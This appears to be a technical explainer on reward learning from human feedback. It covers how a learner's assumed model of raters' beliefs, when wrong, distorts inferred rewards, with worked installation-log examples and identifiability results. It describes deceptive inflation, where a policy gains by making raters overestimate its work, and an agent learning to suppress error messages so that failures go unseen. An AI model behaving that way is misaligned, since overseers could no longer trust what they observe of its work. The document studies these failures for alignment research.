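# How errors in the assumed model of raters' beliefs distort inferred rewards

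## How a reward learner corrects for what raters believe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers show a person, the rater, two samples of behaviour and ask which is better. An algorithm, the learner, uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to behaviour. Further training then adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to score highly under that function. Developers have used variants of RLHF to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

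Reward learning usually assumes that the rater saw what happened, which is often false. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it, and gave good marks to the wrong behaviour. Raters have many more chances to make this kind of mistake with an agent that installs software or browses the web, because much of its work happens out of their view.

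One way to correct for a rater's mistaken belief is to model it. If the learner accounts for the rater's belief that the hand had closed on the ball, it can attribute the good marks to grasping rather than hovering. This requires a belief model, which is an assumption about what a rater believes happened, given what the rater observed. Nobody can write down an exact belief model for a real person, so the practical question is how much an inexact one distorts the inferred reward and harms the policy trained on it.

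### Comparisons and the Boltzmann rule

Call a complete run of the system a trajectory, $\tau$, and the total reward along it the return, $G(\tau)$. Raters cannot report $G$ as a number, but they can say which of two trajectories they prefer. The standard model of that choice is the Boltzmann rule, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\tau) - G(\tau')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

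The rater usually picks the trajectory with the higher return and errs more often when the two returns are close. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the rater is. With $\beta = 1$, the rater picks the better trajectory about 88% of the time when the returns differ by 2, and chooses at random when they are equal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rule as the core of standard RLHF.

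Reward learning depends on $\sigma$ having an inverse. A learner that sees one trajectory win 88% of the time can infer a lead of 2. With enough comparisons and a rater who sees everything, it recovers the return of every trajectory up to one constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect how policies rank, because it shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

### Raters who compare what they believe happened

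Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, change one assumption in this picture. Their rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, forms a belief about which trajectory produced it, and compares expected returns under that belief. Write $B(\tau \mid o)$ for the probability the rater assigns to trajectory $\tau$ after seeing $o$. Put these numbers in a table with one row per observation and one column per trajectory, and the result is the belief matrix $B$. Multiplying it by the return gives the observation return, the return a rater expects given an observation:

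$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

The choice rule keeps its form, with the observation return in place of the return:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]\big).$$

The only constraint on the rater's belief is that each row of $B$ must sum to 1, so the rater may be arbitrarily gullible or suspicious. The Boltzmann rule is a stronger assumption, and Lang and colleagues say it is false of real people. They consider it an optimistic simplification and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

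One of their examples shows what the change does. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. A "verbose" flag would prove that the installation worked, but it prints a long log that the rater would rather not see. The version below is simplified to a single step. In the original, the installation can fail, and an agent that skips NumPy still earns 1. Here the installation always succeeds, and skipping it earns 0. The rater trusts a silent log with probability $p$.

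| Observation | Silent success (return 6) | Skipped (return 0) | Verbose success (return 5) | Observation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | $p$ | $1-p$ | 0 | $6p$ |
| Verbose log | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The three middle columns are the belief matrix. At $p = 0.5$, the rater values a silent log at 3 and a verbose log at 5, so with $\beta = 1$ the rater prefers the verbose log 88% of the time.

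A naive learner assumes the rater saw everything. It mistakes the observation return for the true return, so it assigns 3 to a silent success and 5 to a verbose one. A policy trained on those numbers uses the verbose flag, although the best choice was the silent installation, with a true return of 6. The regret, which is the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the inferred reward, is 1. Lang and colleagues call this pattern overjustification, because the agent gives up true return to make good work visible.

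More trust does not fix the naive learner. At $p = 0.9$ the silent log is worth 5.4 to the rater, which is more than 5, but the naive learner assigns 5.4 to any action that leaves a silent log, including skipping the installation. Installing therefore earns the policy no more than skipping. In the original example, where an attempt can visibly fail, skipping can earn strictly more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gains by making the rater overestimate it. They prove that when naive training favours a policy other than the truly best one, at least one of these two patterns must appear, provided each trajectory always produces the same observation.

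A belief-aware learner puts a belief matrix between the return and the predicted choice. Let $\hat B$ be the matrix it assumes, and $G_\theta$ the return implied by a reward model with parameters $\theta$. If the rater preferred $o_k$ to $o_k'$ in comparison $k$, the learner looks for the $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\hat B G_\theta)(o_k) - (\hat B G_\theta)(o_k')]\big).$$

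Apart from $\hat B$, this is ordinary reward learning. A wrong $\hat B$ can change the ranking of policies. The formula also needs a value for $\beta$, but an error there matters less because, with plentiful data, it only scales all the inferred returns by the same positive factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### What stays open when the belief model is right

Even if $\hat B$ equals $B$ exactly and comparisons are unlimited, the learner can still fail to recover the return. In the installation example at $p = 0.5$, the rater's choices fix the value of a silent log at 3, relative to 5 for the verbose log. Any returns for silent success and skipping that average 3 fit those choices perfectly, including 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 12 and −6. A learner that infers 0 for silent success and 6 for skipping trains an agent to skip the work, and further comparisons between these logs can't correct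 the error.

Lang and colleagues characterise this leftover freedom exactly. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function $\tilde G$ produces the same choice probabilities as the true $G$ if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

for some constant $c$. The kernel of $B$, $\ker B$, contains every change to the return that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. Adding 6 to skipping and subtracting 6 from silent success is such a change when the rater thinks the two equally likely. The other symbol, $\Gamma$, stands for the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states, discounted if need be, into the return of a trajectory. Its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, is the set of all returns that one can build in this way. A change in the intersection is therefore invisible in the feedback and also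 consistent with some assignment of rewards to states. Lang and colleagues call the intersection the ambiguity.

Because $\sigma$ is one-to-one, identical choice probabilities imply identical differences in observation return. So $B\tilde G$ and $BG$ differ by a constant $c$. Each row of $B$ sums to 1, so $B$ leaves constants unchanged, and $\tilde G - G - c$ lies in the kernel of $B$. It also lies in the image of $\Gamma$, because $\tilde G$, $G$ and the constant return $c$ all come from state rewards.

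If every trajectory produces one fixed observation and at least two trajectories look alike, the matrix has more columns than rows, so its kernel must contain nonzero changes to the returns. Only $\Gamma$ can then remove the ambiguity, and in the full NumPy example it does. The return for installing Python and skipping NumPy equals the return for installing Python and then failing at NumPy, minus the return for failing at NumPy without Python, plus the return for doing nothing. Each of the last three runs leaves a log with only one explanation, so the rater's feedback determines their returns and therefore the first return as well, leaving no ambiguity.

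In a companion example, the correction can fail even when the learner has a perfect model of raters' beliefs. An agent installs graphics-card software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average reward of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely raters think each is. The learner may therefore assign an arbitrarily high reward to success with errors suppressed, and the policy then learns to hide its errors.

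Correcting for raters' beliefs can do harm. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three options in which two look identical and are equally good, and the third is better. The naive learner correctly ranks the third option highest. A belief-aware learner, even with the correct matrix, might divide the value of the two lookalikes so unevenly that it ranks one of them above the third.

### What goes wrong when the belief model is wrong

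Misspecification, a difference between the assumed model of the rater and the true one, is a separate problem from ambiguity. Ambiguity comes from missing information, which more varied observations or stronger assumptions about the reward can supply. A learner with a misspecified model may have all the feedback it needs and still misinterpret it.

To see misspecification alone, suppose that other feedback has already fixed the value of skipping at 0, much as the other logs fix it in the full example. The rater's true trust in a silent log is $p$, and the learner assumes $q$. The rater values the silent log at $6p$. The learner attributes that value to silent success with weight $q$ and to skipping with weight $1-q$, and solves $q\,x + (1-q)\cdot 0 = 6p$. It infers $x = 6p/q$. With $p = 0.5$:

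| Assumed trust $q$ | Inferred return of silent success | Choice (verbose is worth 5) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | silent | 0 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | silent | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | tie | 0 or 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | verbose | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | verbose | 1 |

At $q = 0.75$ the belief-aware learner makes the same wrong choice as the naive learner, which also values silent success at about 3 below its true worth. The last row's figure for silent success is identical to the naive learner's, though the naive learner also gives skipping a 3.

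The inferred return is wrong whenever $q$ differs from $p$, but the policy stays correct until $q$ exceeds $1.2p$. If $p$ is above 5/6, no value of $q$ up to 1 can flip the choice. The tolerable error depends on the available options. If the verbose printout lowered the value of success to the rater by only 0.1, to 5.9, overestimating trust by 2% would flip the choice, but the rater would lose only 0.1.

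Underestimating the rater's trust can be harmful, and it looks safe in the table only because of the options included there. Suppose an attempt succeeds only half the time and a visible failure has a return of −10. A silent attempt is then worth −2 on average, and skipping is better. A learner that assumes $q = 0.25$ estimates the attempt's value at +1 and trains the agent to make it.

None of these errors shows up as a bad fit. With $q = 0.75$, the learner predicts a value of $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ for the silent log, which is what the rater's choices imply. More comparisons don't help either. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related setting in which preferences follow the correct beliefs about hidden states, but the learner has to compute those beliefs from an inexact model of the environment. Their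 bound on the reward error includes a sampling term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and a separate term for the inexact model that remains.

When no ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return. In their toy simulations, a learner with the right matrix mostly finds the best policy in cases where the naive learner misses it. Whether these results help in practice depends on how large the errors in a real belief model are likely to be, and such errors can enter in several places.

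### Where the errors come from

The learner may be wrong about what the rater saw. If the training software produced the log and the rater read all of it, the learner knows the observation for certain. If the rater skims the log or watches events in the physical world, the learner can at best assign a probability to each possible observation. It can then learn the rater's choice probabilities only as averages over those observations. Lang and colleagues show that the learner can sometimes still recover the return from these averages, but it needs an accurate model of what the rater sees as well as what the rater believes.

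The rater's prior expectations of the AI matter just as much. After a silent log, a rater who reasons by Bayes' rule forms a belief that depends on how often they expected the agent to install quietly and how often they expected it to skip. Someone who expected 30% quiet installations and 30% skips arrives at $p = 0.5$. A learner that assumes the same rater expected only 10% skips computes $q = 0.75$, so it picks the wrong policy in the table above. These expectations can also become outdated, because training changes the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues show that even naive scoring gives each policy its correct expected return in the idealised case where the rater knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly.

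Raters' expectations about the AI can affect their feedback in another way. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also judge behaviour by what they think the agent is capable of doing next. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives flawlessly prefers the cliff road, and one who doubts this prefers the detour, though both saw the same behaviour and agree about what happened. The matrix $B$ doesn't include this kind of belief, so a learner could get every entry right and still misinterpret the comparison.

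Raters may also be wrong about how the environment works. In the installation example with failures put back in, a rater might expect a quiet attempt 60% of the time and a skip 30% of the time. If this rater thinks half of all attempts fail, they will believe that a silent log means success with probability 0.5. If the installer in fact almost never fails, and the learner assumes the rater knows this, the learner computes $q = 2/3$, which is again past the tie. Dandekar and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, which considers raters with mistaken beliefs of this sort and tries to infer those beliefs along with the reward.

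Raters' beliefs also depend on how well they can interpret the evidence. A rater who doesn't know that the installer prints nothing when it succeeds may take the lack of output to mean that the installation failed. Raters can misjudge evidence even when they see all of it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a rater can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. If the belief model assumes that this rater has an expert's beliefs, and the rater praises a convincing but faulty proof, the reward learner will infer a reward for faulty proofs in general.

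The last difficulty is that the columns of the matrix represent complete trajectories, and nobody looking at a log of thousands of lines holds a probability distribution over all the sequences of states that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model. Lang and Forré suppose instead that raters think in features, higher-level properties such as "the ball is in the hand", but they point out that no explicit specification of a rater's features exists. A learner therefore has to guess which features the rater uses before it can assign probabilities to them.

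## What feedback cannot reveal about a rater's beliefs

Comparisons depend on both what raters believe and what they value, so if nobody can write down a rater's belief matrix $B$, a learner could look for the pair of $B$ and $G$ that best predicts the comparisons. Lang and colleagues say that a learner cannot infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. They cite an impossibility result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a person's reward from their actions. The result applies to raters because stating a preference is also an action.

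### Any behaviour fits any reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking a person's reward to their actions. The rule is usually that people act optimally, or optimally with random errors, as under the Boltzmann rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without assuming a rule in advance.

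They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. They assume the learner knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would teach it nothing.

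Even this learner can't rule out a single reward function. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$ there is a planner with $p(R) = \pi$, because one planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. That is the whole proof. The pairs that fit include some very odd descriptions of a person:

| Pair | Description of the person |
|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Wants nothing, and would act this way whatever the reward |
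| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Wants only to take the observed action in each state, and takes it |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Wants only to avoid the observed actions, and always does what they want least |
| $(-p, -R)$ | Has the opposite of the true reward, and pursues it backwards |

Here $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$, and $p_g$ is a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. $R_\pi$ assigns 1 to the observed action and 0 to any other. A minus sign before a planner means the planner first negates the reward, so the two negations in the last row cancel.

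An AI that acts on such an inference can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals: whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. The half comes from pairing each reward with its negative. If $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

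The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the AI does. For the $R$ that makes it largest, at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that maximum. Since the learner can't rule out either reward, it can't rule out a regret that large.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, can't separate a person's reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Applying $p$ to $R$ yields $\pi$ and takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. A short program can also build each of the first three pairs in the table from $\pi$, so those pairs are among the simplest available. The fourth pair adds only two minus signs to the true one, so the two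 are almost equally simple.

The claim that the true planner-reward pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. A realistic planner has to record how biased people are and in which situations. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a correct planner would have to capture the size of that effect for both chocolate and wine. The policy alone doesn't settle how biased people are, because people disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind.

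The results also depend on the programming language. The true pair would be the simplest in a language contrived to encode it as a single digit. The formal results cover languages in which operations like "apply this planner" or "reverse this reward" are short to write. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make the true pair the simplest, although for the two greedy pairs that result requires planners that can read the reward function's source code.

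One objection is that the planners in the table are absurd, because nobody is indifferent to everything or always does what they want least. A learner might exclude such extremes by requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would remove the first three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest. It wouldn't remove the fourth pair either, because reversing a planner or a reward hardly changes its complexity.

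A similar argument applies to physics, but the ambiguity there is harmless if the aim is only to describe a system's history. That history can be split into laws and initial conditions in many ways, and the simplest split needn't be the one physicists use, but every split that fits gives the same history. A reward learner needs the right split between planner and reward, because it discards the planner and optimises the reward.

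*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* raises the doubt that the result seems highly theoretical, since people can usually tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must be relying on shared assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have derived them from observation alone. Reward learning therefore remains possible, provided that some of the learner's assumptions about the rater come from outside the feedback.

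The objection to extreme planners is more convincing for RLHF than for inverse reinforcement learning in general. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with a positive $\beta$ has already excluded raters who tend to choose what they like least and raters who choose at random regardless of what they like. If only the belief matrix is unknown, far fewer planners are possible. Economists have studied a similar case, in which the person is fully rational and only their beliefs and values are unknown.

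### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

In the theory of subjective expected utility, a person gives each state of the world $s$ a probability $\mu(s)$. An option $f$ delivers an outcome $f_s$ in each state, and the person picks the option with the highest value of $\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f_s)$. The subscript on $u_s$ allows the same outcome to be worth more in some states than in others. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out what follows. Take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state a positive probability, and rescale the utilities by the ratio of the two:

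$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s.$$

Then $\tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s = \mu(s)\,u_s$ in every state. Each option keeps its expected utility, so the new belief and utilities predict the same choices.

His example is a woman whose husband has a serious illness and will either recover or stay paralysed. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If he recovers she is \$10,000 down, and if he doesn't she is \$90,000 up. At least two accounts explain her indifference:

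| Her belief that he recovers | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he does not | Expected loss (thousands) | Expected gain (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 1 × 90 = 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 0.1 × 9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 1/9 × 90 = 9 |

In the example, the second row is true. She thinks he will probably not recover, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they could spend it together. Economists usually choose the first row by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, and no choice among such bets can refute that assumption. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, wrote to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

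Either row is enough to predict whether she buys insurance. An earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), adds an employer who will extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and who wants to use her belief as the estimate. The first row would mislead the employer badly. A reward learner has the same difficulty when inferring utilities instead of beliefs, because assuming the wrong belief leads it to infer the wrong utilities.

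### The same exchange in a belief matrix

The bets in the insurance example can vary the payoff in one state at a time, so only a separate rescaling for each state preserves every choice. Raters' comparisons reveal much less. They give one number per observation, the observation return, and this allows exchanges that mix trajectories together. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per trajectory. Then

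$$BG = (BM^{-1})(MG).$$

A learner that assumes the belief matrix $BM^{-1}$ and infers the return $MG$ predicts every comparison as well as a learner that knows the truth. To pass as a real belief matrix and a real return, the new pair has to meet three conditions:

1. Each row of $BM^{-1}$ must sum to 1. This is guaranteed if each row of $M$ sums to 1, because $M$ and its inverse then leave constants unchanged.
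2. No entry of $BM^{-1}$ may be negative, although $M$ itself may contain negative numbers.
3. The new return $MG$ must lie in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, so that some assignment of rewards to states produces it.

The installation example meets all three. For silent success and skipping, with the rater's trust again at 0.5, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3/2 & -1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

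The returns change from (6, 0) to (4, 0), and the belief changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), which matches the overtrusting model that led the agent to the verbose flag. The same construction works for any assumed trust $q$ above 0 if 2/3 is replaced by $p/q$ and 1/3 by $1 - p/q$.

The conditions do exclude some errors. With 0.4 in place of 2/3, silent success would be worth 2.4, and the rater's trust would have to be 1.25, which is too high for a probability. Silent success must therefore be worth at least 3, the value of the silent log. But because the rater's trust is unknown, silent success could be worth more or less than 5, the value of the verbose option. This restores the ambiguity about the best action that the other logs had removed.

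Researchers in other fields describe the same exchange between beliefs and rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of travellers' beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out relevant states. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's rewards as part of its world model and studies how far behaviour can identify that model. It focuses on changes in the environment, because models that fit the same past behaviour can then make different predictions.

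### When a wrong belief model shows

Feedback can reveal that some belief models are wrong. Suppose there are $n$ distinct observations and $d$ free reward parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$. A learner that assumes $\hat B$ can only produce observation returns of the form $\hat B \hat G$, with $\hat G$ in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, and these span at most $d$ dimensions. If $n$ is larger than $d$, some patterns of preference lie outside that space, so a wrong $\hat B$ may leave an error that no reward can remove. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, the learner can usually make any $\hat B$ fit by choosing a suitable reward. The exceptions are matrices that treat some observations as redundant, for example by giving two logs the same row when raters clearly prefer one of them.

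Consider a task that ends in success, worth 10, or failure, worth 0. Raters see a clean log, a log with a warning or a log with an error, and they put the chance of success at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The observation returns are 9, 5 and 1. With three observations and two free parameters, the learner has a chance of noticing a mistake:

| Assumed chance of success (clean, warning, error) | Inferred return of success | Inferred return of failure | Fit |
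|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 (correct) | 10 | 0 | exact |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | none fits | none fits | visible error |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 15 | −5 | exact |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 | 10 | exact |

The second row fails because raters value the warning log halfway between the other two. Under the assumed beliefs, its value would have to be three quarters of the way from the lower value to the higher one, whatever success and failure are worth.

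The models in the last two rows are just as wrong, yet they fit the feedback exactly. In the third row, the learner underestimates how much raters infer from the logs, so it overestimates the difference in reward between success and failure. An action that succeeds 40% of the time is worth 4, but this learner values it at 3. An agent trained on the learner's values would choose a safe option worth 3.5 over that action and lose 0.5. The fourth row recreates Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair without an irrational planner. The learner assumes that raters maximise expected return but want failure, and that they take evidence of success as evidence of failure and vice versa. It therefore trains the agent to fail.

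Assuming that raters trust clean logs more than error logs would exclude the fourth row but not the third. That assumption is sensible, but nothing in the comparisons supports it. A good fit therefore shows only that the belief model and the return are compatible with each other. A bad fit is also hard to interpret, because the Boltzmann rule may be wrong or the data may come from several raters with different beliefs. Large reward models make fit an even weaker test, because a neural network that can give almost any value to any trajectory can fit the comparisons despite most mistakes in $\hat B$.

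### Assumptions that restore identification

Economists have studied this problem for decades in work on dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys that work and its machine-learning counterpart. The beliefs in their setting are about what an action will lead to, whereas a rater's beliefs are about what has already happened, but in both cases the unknowns outnumber the data. By their count, with 10 states and 2 actions, a researcher has 10 independent choice probabilities from which to infer 211 parameters for beliefs, rewards and patience.

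Researchers usually handle unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. For raters, this would mean that the probability of success they assign to an installation with a silent log equals the share of silent logs that come from successful installations. A developer with access to the full runs could compute that share. But the assumption fails for raters with outdated or mistaken expectations, who are the reason for modelling beliefs. Rawat and Rust add that "model-free" methods, which never estimate how the environment behaves, also assume rational expectations implicitly, because they use recorded outcomes in place of the person's beliefs.

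Settling the beliefs still leaves the reward open when the data are actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result. However rich the data, one can attach an arbitrary number $h(s)$ to each state and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

without changing the behaviour, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $p$ the transition probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points to an extreme case: the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, used as a reward, reproduces the behaviour perfectly. RLHF has an advantage here, because it compares whole trajectories. Under typical technical conditions, as Lang and colleagues note, changes of this kind shift every return by the same constant and leave the best policy alone.

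To determine the reward, economists often assume they know the value of one action in each state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, Peter Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on the story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but the estimated rewards are wrong.

Researchers can also infer beliefs when they know the reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players served suboptimally.

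The same idea works in the installation example. If the learner knows that success is worth 6 and skipping is worth 0, a rater who values a silent log at 3 must have a trust of 0.5. One valuation is enough when a log has two possible explanations. With three, it gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, so the learner also needs comparisons under a second set of known returns.

Observing people in varied environments helps identify their reward only under strict conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, but the researcher must already know the dynamics that people have in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that with an unrestricted planner, watching someone in many tasks may not help at all.

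Showing raters the same runs through different logs could help separate their beliefs from their values. If one log reveals everything, comparisons based on it determine the returns, and the learner can treat those returns as known when it infers beliefs from comparisons based on the other logs. This works only if raters apply the same values whichever log they see and understand what the full log shows. It wouldn't help with a faulty proof that the rater already sees in full.

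### Asking raters what they believe

The learner could also ask raters what they believe, separately from collecting their feedback. Economists who ask people for their beliefs usually pay them for accurate answers. Under a quadratic scoring rule, someone who reports probability $r(s)$ for the state that turns out to be true receives $100\,(1 - (1 - r(s))^2)$. A person who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting their actual belief.

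A person with a stake in the outcome may do better by misreporting their beliefs. The woman in the insurance example believes that her husband has a 10% chance of recovery, but money is worth far more to her if he recovers, so she wants the payment to be high in that case. Tsakas calculates that she would report 90%. A user who judges an agent's work on their own computer also has a stake in the outcome. A hired rater has no obvious stake in whether an installation succeeds, so an ordinary scoring rule may be good enough for them.

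In his later paper, Tsakas gets around the stake by asking about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so she has no reason to misreport that. She says that the chance he took the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Let $x$ be her overall probability of recovery during the trial. Her answers have to average to the known 50%:

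$$0.8\,x + 0.4\,(1 - x) = 0.5, \qquad x = 0.25.$$

The chance that he recovers and took the placebo is then $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives a 10% chance that he recovers if he takes it. A placebo doesn't change his chance of recovery, so she also believes he has a 10% chance of recovering without the trial.

The method still relies on assumptions, but they are easier to defend. The woman must have no stake in the treatment once she knows the outcome, she must accept the 50% figure, and she must think that a placebo changes nothing. Choice data can sometimes refute these conditions but never confirm them. Her answers must also differ between the two outcomes, because any $x$ would fit if she said 50% in both cases. Another of his proxies is a prognosis from either an expert or a charlatan. A developer might try something similar by telling raters that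 an automatic checker approved the installation, and that the checker is worthless half the time.

A simpler method identifies only the direction of a misreport. In Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, a supporter of a political candidate first reports the candidate's chance of winning, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy with a better chance at a fixed prize. The experimenter then offers a choice between two fifty-fifty lotteries. One delivers either both the prize and a donation to the campaign or neither, and the other delivers exactly one of the two. A supporter who values the prize more after a victory wants it to come with the donation, which makes victory more likely. Choosing the first lottery therefore shows that the report was too high, and choosing the second shows that it was too low. The direction alone would be useful to a belief-aware learner, because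 overestimating a rater's trust leads to different mistakes than underestimating it.

These methods recover a belief about a small number of possibilities, but a belief matrix has a row for every log a rater might see. A developer could therefore elicit only a sample of the rows and would have to model the rest. Rawat and Rust report relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on distinguishing people who optimise badly from people with wrong beliefs. They conclude that identification requires strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about rewards and beliefs. They also cite cases where such assumptions worked well enough. For example, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted the treated group's behaviour.

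Some predictions hold even when the data can't separate beliefs from rewards. Rawat and Rust cite proofs of this by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, among others. In a simple case from the installation example, the learner picks the right action whatever level of trust it assumes, as long as the rater's actual trust in a silent log is above 5/6.

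## Error bounds when the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

A developer who can't recover a rater's beliefs exactly may still estimate them closely. In the installation example, a learner that assumes trust $q$ when the rater's trust is $p$ infers a return of $6p/q$ for a silent success. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.55$, it infers 5.45 instead of 6. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, the mistake in trust is the same size, but the learner infers 3, half the true return. The error is larger in the second case because the learner divides by the trust it assumes, which is smaller.

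Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for whole belief matrices. If the true matrix leaves no ambiguity and the learner's matrix is close enough to it, the error in the inferred return is at most a constant times the error in the matrix. This constant can be very large, so the result's practical value depends on what determines it.

### The robustness theorem

Let the learner's matrix be $\hat B = B + \Delta$, with $\|\Delta\| \le \rho$. Here $\|G\|$ is the Euclidean length of a list of returns $G$, and $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch such a list. Suppose the learner has unlimited comparisons, which determine the observation return $BG$ exactly, up to the usual added constant. All the error then comes from $\Delta$.

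Let $A$ be the matrix $B$ restricted to $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, the returns that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Without ambiguity, $A$ never maps two different returns to the same observation return. Then $A^TA$ has an inverse, and

$$G = (A^TA)^{-1}A^T(BG).$$

This is the formula for linear regression, with the observation returns as the data and the trajectory returns as the unknown coefficients. The learner applies the same formula with its own matrix $\hat A$:

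$$\tilde G = (\hat A^T\hat A)^{-1}\hat A^T(BG).$$

When no return reproduces the data exactly, the formula gives the one whose predictions are closest to the data in squared distance. Maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices would then give a somewhat different return, but the two methods agree whenever an exact fit exists.

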